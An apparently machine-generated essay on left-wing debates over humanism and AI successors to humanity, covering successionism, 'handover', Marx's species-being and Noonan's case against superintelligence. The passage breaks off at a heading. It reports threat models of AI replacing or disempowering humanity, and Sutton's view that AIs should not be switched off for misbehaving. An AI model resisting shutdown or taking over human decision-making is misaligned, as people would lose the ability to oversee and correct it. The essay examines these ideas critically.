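# Humanism, antihumanism and machine successors to humanity in left-wing thought

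## What would it mean for machines to succeed humanity, and why does the left disagree about it?

Humanism is a family of views holding that human beings share a nature, make their own history, and come first in politics and morals. The left has argued over it since Marx's day. Some socialists read Marx as wanting to free human capacities from capitalism. Others hold that "humanity" is an abstraction that hides class conflict, that the word has always covered some people better than others, or that it names a limit technology lets people outgrow.

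For most of its history, the left's dispute over humanism was about people. Now some AI researchers and entrepreneurs argue that humanity should accept, or even welcome, machines that take its place. A Marxist who thinks socialism exists to develop human powers has an obvious objection. It is much less clear what objection, if any, an antihumanist who attacks the idea of "Man" would have.

A *machine successor* is an AI system, or a population of them, that takes over humanity's place as the beings who shape the future. *Successionism* is the view that humanity should accept or promote its succession by AI, even at the price of extinction. The two come apart: a person can expect a machine successor and dread it. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, have each defended some version of successionism, but it does not seem to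 be a common position even in San Francisco, according to the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*. It may spread. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* contains a forecast that it will, on the ground that the risks of AI are painful to think about and that a doctrine which presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable takes the pain away. (That would explain why people come to believe the doctrine. It has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true.)

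### Replacement, transformation and disempowerment

"Machines succeed humanity" can describe very different futures, and a theory that condemns one may permit another. The philosopher Émile Torres drew the most useful distinction in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), separating autonomous AIs that people build from scratch and that then displace them from posthumans who are extensions of us, either transformed human beings or their descendants.

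In the first case, the *replacement case*, separately built AI systems take over and human beings die out, by violence or by peaceful decline. Torres compares this to letting an invasive species loose on an island. In a gentler version, machines would do the work and run the institutions, fewer people would have children each decade, and the last of them would die old and well looked after. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "an intermediary step" and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk used the same word, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace our species, although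 he did not say in the post what would happen to people afterwards.

In the *transformation case*, human beings use technology to change themselves until their descendants are no longer human. Suppose a woman takes drugs that stop her ageing, her daughter edits the genes of her own children, and a grandchild has a brain scan and carries on as software. Eventually no humans are left, although nobody has been killed. Torres's examples are Sam Altman of OpenAI, who signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for digitization, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might help humanity go beyond its physical limits, while warning of the risks. Torres interprets both men as "pro-extinctionists", but none of the remarks quoted from either man calls for biological humans to die out, and Torres grants that Amodei would probably never call for this in public.

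The line between these two cases is not perfectly sharp. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children, whom no parent would want to switch off for misbehaving. If the comparison holds, replacement looks more like inheritance. Torres distinguishes the cases by descent, since the AIs in the replacement case have no evolutionary relation to the people who made them.

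In the *disempowerment case*, human beings survive but AI systems make the decisions that matter. People in AI circles call the voluntary form "handover". In Teslo's description, humanity gives up control of its future to a godlike AI, and people are kept in comfort in a civilization they no longer direct. She names the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as the most concrete account. In that scenario, which the project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Torres, it ends with people willingly giving all power to AIs they have come to trust.

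People could also lose power to machines without meaning to give it away. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Kulveit and colleagues on how economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences as people delegate more to AI in small steps. It also reports the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three routes to disempowerment, in which AI systems exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

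Teslo distinguishes handover from successionism because supporters of handover want people to live. But on the definition above, the AI in charge is still a machine successor, because humanity can lose its place without anyone dying. Handover is also the case that industry insiders argue about most openly. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in December that most AI companies know that handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only alternative he sees that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI at all.

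### Four words that sound alike

On the left, *humanism* mainly means *Marxist humanism*, which reads Marx as saying that the aim of socialism is to free and develop human capacities. Marxist humanists start from his 1844 manuscripts and the idea of species-being in them, by which he meant the conscious, social production he thought distinctive of human life.

*Antihumanism* is the view that the concepts of "human nature" and "Man" are products of particular societies and cannot serve as the foundation of a theory. On the left, the term mainly refers to the *theoretical antihumanism* of the French philosopher Louis Althusser and his followers, who explain history through social relations and hold that the concept of "man" explains nothing in it. An antihumanist in this sense need not be hostile to human beings.

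*Posthumanism* is a broader term. The relevant version here is *critical posthumanism*, theory that denies "Man" a central or superior place among living beings and machines. Its best-known representatives on the left are Rosi Braidotti and other feminist theorists who draw on Donna Haraway's work. The adjective "posthuman" is confusing because Torres and the transhumanists use it for a future kind of being, enhanced or digital, while critical posthumanists mostly use it to describe people as they already are, entangled with animals, tools and one another and holding no privileged position.

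*Transhumanism* is the project of using technology to overcome the biological limits of human beings. Its proponents, as quoted in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?* (Steinhoff and Kjøsen, 2021), want to use "applied reason" to eliminate ageing and greatly enhance intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Transhumanism is closer to humanism than its name suggests, because it still aims to improve the human condition. Most recent transhumanists have been strongly pro-capitalist, but Steinhoff and Kjøsen trace the idea back to early twentieth-century socialists, including Alexander Bogdanov, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. On today's left, they find transhumanist themes mainly among left accelerationists, who want to redirect the technological development driven by capitalism towards a post-capitalist society. They also note that some contributors to their journal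 issue look to xenofeminism, a feminism that rejects nature as a limit.

So a transhumanist may welcome the transformation case and be appalled by replacement. An antihumanist, as such, has said nothing about either.

### Explanation, standing and what ought to happen

People confuse the four words partly because those who use them are answering different questions. Some are explaining what drives history, such as human choices or the structure of an economy. Others are making claims about moral standing, meaning whose interests count and how much. Others are saying what ought to happen to humanity.

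Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of successionists as people who regard AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution", believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that we should hand over the world to them. This combines a claim about where history is going, a claim about moral standing, and a claim about what we should do. Successionists need all three, but the third doesn't follow from either of the others. Evolution has produced many things that nobody is obliged to help along, and a being can be morally better than others without acquiring a right to what belongs to them.

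Even if Althusser is right that social relations, and not "man", explain why feudalism gave way to capitalism, it does not follow that human extinction would be unimportant. A historian who explains a famine by property law can still think the deaths mattered. Indifference to extinction would require a further premise, such as "only what explains history has value", and it is hard to see who would accept it. Critical posthumanists come closer to that view because they make a claim about moral standing, denying that humans rank above machines. But this does not mean that machines rank above humans, and even if they did, it would remain open whether humans should make way for them.

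The left disagrees about machine successors in large part because its currents inherited positions on different questions, under names that make them sound like rival answers to one question. But some of the disagreement is real. Marxist humanists and critical posthumanists differ over whether there is anything distinctively human whose loss would be different in kind from any other.

### "It only predicts words"

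Much of the left would say that the question of a machine successor does not arise, because the machines only predict the next word. Dan Kagan-Kans collected examples of this view in *The left is missing out on AI*, a survey of left-wing publications that the AI newsletter Transformer ran in February 2026. A writer in *The Nation* compared what an AI "knows" with what a calculator knows about 2 plus 3. *The New Republic* published the claim that chatbots cannot think or understand language, *The New York Review of Books* that they regurgitate and rearrange old text, and *n+1* that they have pattern-processing power without judgment. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

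Kagan-Kans traces all this to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 with Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues. Her argument deserves to be taken more seriously than its popular versions are. She says that language models train only on form, the strings of words themselves, whereas meaning lies in the connection between words and things in the world. A system trained only on words therefore cannot, in principle, learn what they mean.

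His objections vary in quality. He compares the left's attitude with the right's old denial of climate change, which does not address Bender's argument. His more relevant objections are that a system may have to build some representation of the world to predict text well across an enormous range of cases, and that developers now also train models on which answers people prefer and on working through problems step by step. His best observation is that if Bender's claim holds "in principle", so that no improvement in performance could count against it, then it is a definition of understanding and not a forecast about performance. The writers who repeat the claim third-hand treat it as a forecast. A contributor to *n+1* predicted in autumn 2025 that progress, "already slowing", would stall, and Kagan-Kans notes that three markedly stronger models came out within weeks.

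According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released in October 2026 what it presented as solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. The count is second-hand, and some of the solutions may turn out to be wrong. Even a few correct ones would be evidence against the view that AI only rearranges old text, because nobody had written those proofs before, though they would not show that AI systems could run a country.

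We can ask whether machines could displace people without settling what understanding is. Power looms displaced hand weavers without understanding cloth. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says that his case for taking the danger seriously requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that the series will at some point surpass human beings. One can doubt that extrapolation, but the doubt is about what future systems will do. Chin and colleagues assume even less. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it through AI far below superintelligence, even if no AI gains control of anything. That outcome is weaker than the one in the disempowerment case, but it shows that machines don't have to be much like us for people to lose control.

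Bender's argument does bear on moral standing. If AI systems understand nothing and, as a further assumption, feel nothing, then a world in which they replaced humans would have nobody in it. That would be a reason to fear replacement, but it would not make replacement impossible.

The survey may not describe "the left" as a whole, since Kagan-Kans offers quotations rather than a count and names exceptions, such as Senator Bernie Sanders and Aaron Bastani, who wrote *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. (A writer at Aftermath replied that Bastani does not appear to support generative AI.) The journalist Brian Merchant answered with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, while Catherine Bracy, also a progressive, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans in *The Critics are Right*. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* has run a cover story on AI and extinction, though its writer also complained, in *My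 cover story in Jacobin on AI*, that the left by and large was not seriously engaging. The tone among politicians was different later in 2026. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Sanders cites scientists' fears that AI will escape human control, and Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for a ban on superintelligence.

Nearly all of this is about whether the danger is real and who should regulate it. Kagan-Kans also asks for an "ethical view of post-humanism" and finds hardly anyone on the left working on one. That may be a fair description of magazines, but it overlooks the academic left. Steinhoff and Kjøsen had edited a journal issue on Marxism and transhumanism five years earlier, which itself followed more than a century of argument about what, if anything, is worth keeping in the idea of the human.

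### Whose verdict is it?

Marx died in 1883 and Althusser in 1990. Neither wrote about AI successors, and many of the living theorists haven't either. A verdict on any of the three cases can therefore come from one of three sources. A *stated* verdict is one the author gave in print. A *commentator's* verdict comes from a later writer who applied the author's ideas, and is credited to that writer. An *inferred* verdict is one that nobody in the literature has given. It follows from the author's premises, sometimes with an extra premise, and is labelled "inferred".

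Steinhoff and Kjøsen come close to claiming that Marx would have accepted the transformation case when they say that the Marx who wanted to overcome human and natural limits can be read as a transhumanist. Jeff Noonan, writing in the same journal issue, denies that a Marxist transhumanism is possible, because transhumanists aim to overcome the finitude of organic life, whereas Marxists aim to overcome class oppression. Both are commentators' verdicts, and Marx stated neither. Verdicts inferred from a thinker's premises are weaker still, because they show only what those premises permit or forbid, and the thinker might well have given up one of them when faced with the case.

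## What is species-being, and could a machine have it?

Marxist humanists take their idea of what is distinctively human from notebooks that Marx filled between April and August 1844 and never published. The notebooks appeared in 1932, and in English only in 1959, according to Wilde (1998). Readers disagree about how far to rely on them. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1932) thought they showed the origins of the basic categories of Marx's later theory. Charles Barbour, in *Marx’s Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts*, describes a collection of outlines, false starts and abandoned lines of thought. Both may be right, but Barbour's description is a reason not to treat species-being as a finished definition. Marx explains the idea in several places, and a reader who relies on only one of them can reach the wrong conclusion about whether a machine could have it.

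### Free, conscious production

The term comes from the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach. In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), he argued that God is a projection of human powers, which people imagine without their limits and worship as another being. He held that these powers belong to the *Gattung*, the species or kind. Dogs belong to a kind too, but human beings know that they belong to one and build a moral community on that knowledge, as *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* (2012) explains. In *Estranged Labour*, Marx applied this argument to factory work by comparing the worker to a believer. The more the believer puts into God, the less he keeps for himself, and the worker likewise puts his life into a product that somebody else owns.

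Marx explains what the worker has to lose by comparing people with animals. An animal is "immediately one with its life activity", whereas a human being can make that activity an object of will and consciousness, and so think about it and change it. Bees and beavers build, but only what they or their young immediately need. People also produce when they have no physical need to, and Marx adds that they only truly produce then. They can work to the standard of any species, as a carpenter does when building a nesting box for an owl, and according to the laws of beauty.

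Marx kept a version of this in *Capital*, 23 years later. In a passage quoted in *Essence and Alienation* (Byron, 2016), he says that the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect imagines the building before raising it.

Production is also social, even when a person works alone. In *Private Property and Communism*, Marx describes a solitary scientist who gets both materials and language from other people. In his notes on the economist James Mill, which Byron quotes at length, Marx imagines two people who produce for each other "as human beings". Each enjoys making the product and knowing that it met the other's need. Byron's own example of such production is the reading machine that the inventor Ray Kurzweil built for blind people.

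### Need and suffering

The features described so far don't include hunger, and some accounts of species-being add no others. Byron defines human nature as whatever is unique to human beings, so he assigns hunger and thirst to our "animal nature" instead.

In *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy in General*, another part of the same notebooks, Marx calls the human being "a suffering, conditioned and limited creature, like animals and plants". Suffering here means undergoing things in general, not just pain, because what you depend on lies outside you and beyond your full control. Hunger is his main example. The body needs an object outside itself to sustain itself and exercise its powers. A plant needs the sun in the same way. Marx even says that a being with no object outside itself would be a "non-being", a product of mere thought.

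Marx's target was Hegel, who in Marx's view had equated the human being with self-consciousness and so recognised only mental labour. Marx replies that self-consciousness is a quality of human nature, of a creature with eyes and ears, whereas Hegel treats human nature as a quality of self-consciousness. This may be the passage in the notebooks that bears most directly on AI, since Marx denies that a human being is a mind made only of thinking.

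Marx thinks that human needs develop, and he does not treat them as a defect for production to cure. A starving man cannot care about the form his food takes, and the finest music means nothing to an unmusical ear. The human senses took the whole of history to form. Marx's "rich human being" needs a great deal, and above all needs other people. Need also moves people to act. They feel what they undergo, which makes them passionate, and Marx sees passion as a human power straining towards its object. If he is right, the active and passive sides of human nature are connected, because much of people's activity starts from need.

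Byron could reply that all this is true of us without being distinctively human. But defining human nature by uniqueness makes it depend on what else exists. If a machine produced freely and consciously, conscious production would no longer be part of human nature, even though humans had not changed. Byron could compare humans only with animals, as he sometimes does, but then he needs a reason for leaving machines out. Marx's own words also count against the reply, since he calls eating, drinking and procreating "genuinely human functions", which become merely animal only when people cut them off from the rest of life and make them its sole purpose.

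### What alienation takes away

Marx's 1844 notebooks describe four forms of alienation. A woman who sews shirts in a factory can experience all of them. The shirts belong to the owner, and the more she makes, the more power capital has over her. The sewing isn't her own activity either, because she does it out of necessity and on another person's orders, and she feels at home only when she stops. Marx thinks the capacity for free, conscious production is distinctive of humans, but hers has become a way to pay for food. She also comes to see other people through her position as a worker, so they become strangers to her.

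All four are losses, which means somebody must suffer them. Marx, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, calls the proletariat the "complete loss of man", which can recover itself only through "the complete re-winning of man". In the notebooks, he describes communism as the "return of man to himself". He denies that this return would be to primitive simplicity, and calls communism the first real emergence of human powers. In Wilde's summary, the human essence is "creative social activity", which capitalism alienates and communism would realise.

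Emancipation is for the human beings who were alienated, whether it restores something to them or realises it for the first time. If a thief takes a student's violin, giving a better one to a stranger does not undo the theft. Similarly, if human beings died out and machines produced freely, this would not undo human alienation, because it would give nothing back to the people who suffered it.

The seamstress, however, will probably die long before communism arrives, so the "man" who recovers what she lost must be the species across generations. Marx seems to accept this when he writes that man "repeats himself" in procreation and so always remains the subject of the process. A successionist who compares AIs to our children, as Sutton does, could claim that AIs belong in this line of generations. To assess that claim, we would have to know whether belonging depends on biological descent or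 on being the right kind of creature.

In his essay on Hegel's philosophy of right, published in February 1844, Marx famously says that the criticism of religion ends with the teaching that man is the highest being for man. (The German word *Wesen* can mean "being" or "essence", and the English translation uses both.) He concludes that there is a duty to overthrow all relations that leave people debased, enslaved or abandoned. The words "for man" concern where human beings should find their own standard. Although the phrase is easily read as ranking humans above everything else in the universe, Marx makes no claim in it about how an impartial judge would rank them against other minds.

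So a machine far more intelligent than any person would not refute the phrase. Marx was denying the top position to God, whom believers already held to be all-knowing. His argument that God is imaginary would not work against such a machine, which would also be a human product but would exist. *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* raises a different worry, that "Man", given enough exalted powers, becomes another name for God. The worry is fair if "Man" means an ideal being who creates himself, but much weaker if it means a living creature with bodily needs such as hunger.

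### The sixth thesis

In the sixth of his *Theses On Feuerbach*, short notes written in the spring of 1845, Marx says that the human essence is "no abstraction inherent in each single individual" and that in its reality it is "the ensemble of the social relations". If that means there is no common human nature, his account of alienation has a problem, because there is nothing common to all workers for capitalism to take.

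Many readers have understood it that way. Kamenka (1962), in *The Ethical Foundations of Marxism*, reads the Marx of this period as rejecting his own earlier conception and holding that there is no essential Man apart from real men, whom economic forces shape. Althusser thinks the theses mark the break between the young Marx and the mature one. Others, whom Byron calls historicists, think that people have a nature but that it differs from one mode of production to the next. According to *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back*, the German philosopher Ernst Bloch took a position opposed to Althusser's, that Marx had replaced an abstract humanism of eternal attributes with a real humanism about people whom history transforms.

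The political theorist Norman Geras wrote the best-known defence of a common human nature in Marx, *Marx and human nature* (1983). He argues that the sixth thesis is ambiguous and that we should read it alongside the rest of Marx's work. The thesis could mean that social relations shape what people are like, or that there is nothing to people except social relations, and only the second reading denies a common nature.

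His central argument, in a passage quoted by the blog Resolute Reader (2020), is that differences between people in different societies may come largely from their relations of production, but that Marx uses general and constant human characteristics to explain why people have relations of production, or a history, at all. Similarly, a child in Lisbon grows up speaking Portuguese because of the society around her. The family cat hears the same conversations without learning to speak, so the child's ability to learn a language must also depend partly on her nature.

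The later texts support Geras. In *Human nature and historical materialism*, Geras points out that Marx and Engels criticise writers who leave man's relation to nature out of history in *The German Ideology*, which they began in the same year as the theses. They describe the first historical act as producing the means to satisfy needs. Byron notes that in *Capital*, Marx treats labour as a condition of human existence in every form of society.

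Geras therefore seems right that the sixth thesis does not rule out a common human nature. But we learn little from his argument about what that nature contains. Byron complains that Geras wrote almost nothing on the point. The blog Marxist Theory of Art (2010) objects that he treats human needs as too fixed, when they grow with our powers of production.

The dispute has implications for machines, though neither side drew the following one. If being human consisted only in occupying a place in social relations, an AI agent that took over a programmer's place in a firm would have some claim to being human. On Geras's view, the agent would have the programmer's place but lack the characteristics that explain why people form such relations. But accepting the break with humanism does not by itself mean counting the machine as human. Séve (1974), in *Man in Marxist Theory*, accepts the break and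 still insists that "real men" remain in the theory, where they replace abstract man.

### An AI agent takes the test

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, to build a program that reads documents aloud to blind people. Over four days, the agent drafts a design, divides the work among several copies of itself, writes the code, discards a component that fails its tests, and delivers the program. How much of species-being does the agent have? The answers below are all inferred.

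The agent does well on Marx's functional criteria, which concern what a being can do and don't require it to be an organism. Like Marx's architect, it had a design before it had a program. It can also work to a standard that isn't its own, as when it chooses how a synthetic voice should read a table to someone who cannot see the columns.

Conscious life activity is harder to judge. The agent can keep track of its work, notice that an approach is failing and change the plan, which is one way of making its activity an object for itself. But Marx also says that a human being's *life* is an object for him. It is not obvious that the agent has a life for the program to be part of, or that it experiences anything while it keeps its records. Someone who thinks a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role may say the record-keeping is enough. Marx doesn't settle the matter in the notebooks,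 because he was distinguishing people from animals such as beavers, which don't keep records of their work.

Production beyond immediate need is the strangest criterion to apply to the agent. The agent has no bodily needs, but it isn't free from need in the way a person can be. A woman who paints after dinner is free from hunger because she gets hungry and has eaten. The agent, like a lathe, never gets hungry. If merely lacking needs counted as freedom from them, and people only truly produce in that freedom, the agent would seem to be a truer producer than any human being. The agent also works under instructions, which Marx would not call free activity, though its owners could loosen them.

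The agent passes half the test of sociality. Its language and programming tools came from others, just as the scientist's did, and its program meets a human need, as Kurzweil's machine did. But in the notes on Mill the need is mutual, whereas the agent doesn't need the blind users who need its program.

The agent doesn't need electricity in the way a person needs food. If the company cuts the power for a year and then restores it, the agent can resume at the line where it stopped, but a person who went without food for that long would die.

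The agent appears to meet the first two conditions of alienation, since the company owns what it makes and directs what it does. But the company also owns what its looms make, and a loom is not alienated. The seamstress is alienated because the work goes against something in her. Marx writes that such work ruins the mind and mortifies the body. If the work goes against nothing in the agent, then the company's ownership and control do not amount to alienation.

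If species-being consists only in a kind of activity, a machine could therefore have it. Today's agents may lack consciousness or freedom, but a later system that had both and cooperated with others like it would qualify. A Marxist who held this reading would have to admit that replacing humanity with machines could preserve what Marx thought distinctive of human life, even though it would not free any human beings. If species-being also involves need, a being without needs could not have it, however capable it was. Jeff Noonan draws on Marx's account of need to argue against superintelligence. The reading that includes need is better, because Marx derives passion from suffering and criticizes Hegel for separating thinking from the creature that thinks.

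### Could an artificial being have needs?

A data centre needs electricity, and need in Marx's sense doesn't require feeling, since he says that a plant needs the sun without supposing that the plant feels anything. But a plant makes and repairs itself out of what it takes in, and dies if it can't. Electricity only runs a machine that people built, and the machine can be stored without power and remain intact.

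Engineers could program an agent to act as if it had a need, but the agent wouldn't depend on meeting it. They might add a variable called "hunger" that rises every hour, and have the agent work to lower it. If they deleted the variable, the agent would keep running and probably work better. A person who takes a drug that removes her appetite, by contrast, still starves if she doesn't eat.

A robot that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own worn parts would be a more serious candidate, especially if its memory could not be backed up and decayed permanently when it failed. It would depend on things outside itself much as a plant does. If it also felt the lack of them, it would meet Marx's description of a passionate being. We cannot reliably tell whether a machine feels anything, and perhaps only living organisms can. But that would be a discovery about feeling rather than a consequence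 of Marx's account of need, which does not specify what a being must be made of.

Even then, its species-being would differ from ours. Marx thinks history forms the senses and needs, and the machine would have a different history. It would have to need others, either its own kind or us, and develop new needs as its powers grew. A Marxist humanist could recognise it as a fellow species-being and still deny that its flourishing would make up for what human workers had lost.

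Companies have little commercial reason to build a robot that gets hungry and decays, since those traits would make it a worse tool. But if a company did build one and made it write software on someone else's orders, for customers it would never meet, Marx's description of the factory worker would begin to apply to it.

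## Does Marxism rule out a machine successor?

Even if a machine could have species-being, it would not follow that anyone should build one to replace us. Marxists debate this point most directly in a 2021 special issue of the journal New Proposals, edited by Steinhoff and Kjøsen. In *Marxist Transhumanism?*, Noonan (2021) argues that nobody can coherently be both a Marxist and a transhumanist. In *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, Steinhoff (2021) argues that Marxism has always been transhumanist, though most Marxists have not noticed.

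Noonan and Steinhoff discuss AI successors only in passing, because their subject is transhumanism. But Noonan thinks the transhumanist project ends in an artificial superintelligence, so much of what he says applies directly to machine successors. We have to infer more of Steinhoff's view.

### Three reasons against superintelligence

Noonan begins by defining transhumanism narrowly. He counts people who want better medicine and longer lives as humanists of an old kind, like Condorcet, who hoped in the eighteenth century that death would one day come only from accidents or very slow decay. Real transhumanists, he argues, want to escape organic life altogether and, whether or not they admit it, are working towards a superintelligence that can think whatever it wants into existence.

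He accepts that a superintelligent computer is scientifically possible. He sets aside the differences he sees between human and machine intelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on whether AI "really" thinks. He asks only whether Marxists should want a superintelligence, and gives three reasons why they should not.

Noonan argues that a machine successor would make every theory of society obsolete. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he thinks that theories of justice presuppose certain circumstances, above all that resources are scarce. If there isn't enough concrete for both a clinic and a stadium, someone has to decide which to build. In a democratic society everyone takes part in such decisions, while in a class society the rulers make them for their own benefit. A being that could produce both buildings at will would have nothing to decide. Noonan admits that exploitation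 and alienation would end as well, but only because human society had ended.

He also says that superintelligence of this sort won't arrive within years or decades, "or probably even centuries", whereas socialists are fighting for changes that people need now. Anyone who aims for a distant superintelligence will come to see class struggle as an interruption to technological growth.

Noonan's last point is that a superintelligence wouldn't care about us. What is good for a being depends on its needs, powers and capacities, and these would differ radically from ours. He compares it to a God who has no interest in whether a wide receiver makes the winning catch. He expects a superintelligence to be indifferent to people at best, and at worst to eliminate them as a nuisance. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that societies rarely survive intact after contact with more technologically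 advanced ones.

Noonan concedes that obsolescence and timescale are not enough, since a Marxist could accept both and still want socialism now as the best route to superintelligence later. He is right. A future that has no use for socialism isn't bad for that reason alone, just as nobody regrets that doctors' theories about how to nurse smallpox are obsolete. The case therefore depends on indifference.

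A difference in needs doesn't by itself produce indifference, since a vet can care about a horse whose needs she doesn't share. The colonial comparison also fits poorly. European colonists destroyed other societies largely because they wanted land, labour and gold, and a being that could think gold into existence would have no motive for taking anyone else's. The comparison fits ordinary AI systems much better, since they depend on electricity and land that people also want. Noonan needs the stronger claim that a being without needs could not care about anyone, and he argues for something close to it.

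### Why care might depend on need

For Noonan, the basic humanist value is care for each other's well-being. He thinks it grows out of need, the passive side of species-being. We need food and shelter, so we have to work, and we can only do that together. People form bonds by meeting one another's needs, and come to value those bonds for their own sake. If your neighbour breaks her leg and you cook for her, you give up your evening. Noonan says a connection is "a claim on our time", and that transhumanists want to be free of such claims. A superintelligence that imagined its own world into being would have no neighbours, because nothing would exist outside it.

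He also values the risk that comes with need. He quotes Marx's 1844 remark that if you love someone who doesn't love you back, your love is "a misfortune". Under socialism nobody could buy affection, but people would still have no guarantee of it.

Noonan thinks a human being is an embodied, social and self-conscious agent who struggles against limits, so removing the limits also removes the human being. He therefore calls the transcendence of human needs "tantamount to euthanasia", a charge that would hold even if nobody died by violence.

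This is a plausible account of how people come to care, but it is less clear that care requires need. A retired surgeon who has everything she wants may still volunteer at a clinic. Noonan could fairly reply that she learned what illness is from having a body, but that shows only how human beings learn to care. Engineers might one day build a system that looked after people reliably without ever having been hungry. We could argue about whether it really cared, but it would still keep its patients alive. Noonan therefore gives a good reason not to expect care from a machine by default, but he doesn't show that a machine could never care.

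Noonan's argument works better as a point about people. Suppose a machine met everyone's needs so well that nobody needed anybody else. Your neighbour would no longer have any claim on your time, because the machine would already have cooked for her, probably better than you could. If he is right about where social bonds come from, people would then drift apart, so the objection applies even to a machine that is devoted to them.

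It does require him to say which needs are worth keeping. His general limit is that technology must preserve the organic needs on which the social bond rests, leave room for self-realizing action, and keep people mortal. He allows vaccines, new treatments and much longer lives, with no fixed ceiling. But smallpox also led neighbours to care for one another, and he would hardly have wanted to preserve it for that reason. He needs a way to distinguish needs that hold people together from needs that merely cause suffering, but he offers none, saying that nobody can specify precise limits in advance. He is more definite about death. He expects that after a long and good life, people will decide they have had their fair share and make room for others, without fear, because they will know that those who come after them will live well too.

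### How far away is it?

Forecasts made in 2026 put very capable AI much closer than Noonan did. One of the fastest comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). Clark is not a neutral source, because his company builds such systems.

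Even the slow forecasts are a problem for Noonan. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring the AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

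None of these people was forecasting Noonan's superintelligence. A system that does a lawyer's job better than nearly all lawyers cannot create objects just by thinking, and may never lead to one that can. Noonan could therefore keep his estimate of "centuries" by insisting that superintelligence must be godlike. But then his premise would have little to do with machine successors, because AI that was only better than people at running companies, laboratories and ministries could still replace or disempower humanity.

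He also gives no argument for his dates. He means Ray Kurzweil's Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and transforms everything, but Kurzweil expects it much sooner. *The Transhumanist “Death” of Marxism?* (Davydov, 2020) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that computers will reach the limits set by the laws of physics by the end of this century.

If the timescale premise is wrong, Noonan loses his reason for setting superintelligence aside. He says that political struggle is "for the sake of tomorrow", so by his own standard socialists have to deal with a machine that could displace people within the lifetime of today's apprentices. This doesn't affect his objections to wanting such a machine, because neither the argument about care nor the one about obsolescence depends on a date. It does weaken the rejoinder he takes from Steinhoff, in which a socialist society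 comes first and then develops superintelligence for everyone's benefit, because the machine may well arrive before the society does.

### What Marx wrote about machines

Noonan and Steinhoff both claim Marx's support and can quote him to back it up. Noonan finds three attitudes to technology in Marx's work. In 1844, Marx treats technology as one expression of human creative power, which people develop in response to their needs. In the economic writings of the 1850s and later, he gives technology a larger role. Property relations come to "fetter" the forces of production, a revolution frees them, and people then spend less of their lives on necessary work. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx looks forward to a time when people no longer do work that things could do for them. Noonan concedes that the Marx of these economic writings might well have welcomed AI as potentially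 liberating, and calls them the best evidence for a transhumanist Marx.

The remaining attitude is a nightmare, which Noonan pieces together from scattered remarks. In it, an automated system, which Marx calls a "mechanical monster" with a "demon power", directs the workers' every gesture. Noonan interprets this as a warning about any technological development not guided by human purposes, including under socialism.

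The most important passage for their dispute, which Steinhoff quotes at length, is in the third volume of *Capital*. Marx writes that freedom in production can only mean that "the associated producers" govern their exchange with nature rationally and with the least effort, instead of letting it dominate them. But production "always remains a realm of necessity". The true realm of freedom, where people develop their powers as an end in itself, lies beyond production and can flourish only on that basis. A baker in such a society would still bake, since people need bread, but she might finish by ten and spend the rest of the day rehearsing with a band.

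Steinhoff emphasizes control. Human bodies are part of nature, so if people are to govern their exchange with nature, they must govern their own bodies too. Noonan emphasizes that Marx never separates freedom from necessity, and adds that Marx elsewhere describes wealth under socialism as the "totality of human needs". Marx's "always" supports Noonan on whether necessity is permanent. But another passage in the *Grundrisse* supports Steinhoff. In it, wealth includes mastery over humanity's own nature, and people develop all their powers without measuring them "on a predetermined yardstick". A Marxist who sets a limit in advance on how far people may change their bodies seems to be using such a yardstick.

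For machine successors, it matters more who does the governing. An AI system might run production with even less effort than the associated producers could, but then the producers would not be governing anything. A supporter of handover could point out that Marx's complaint is about domination by "a blind power", and that a well-informed AI would not be blind. Yet Marx's remedy for a blind power is collective control by the producers, not a power with better eyesight. (The inference is mine to the extent that Marx never considered an alternative governor.)

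### Steinhoff's latent transhumanism

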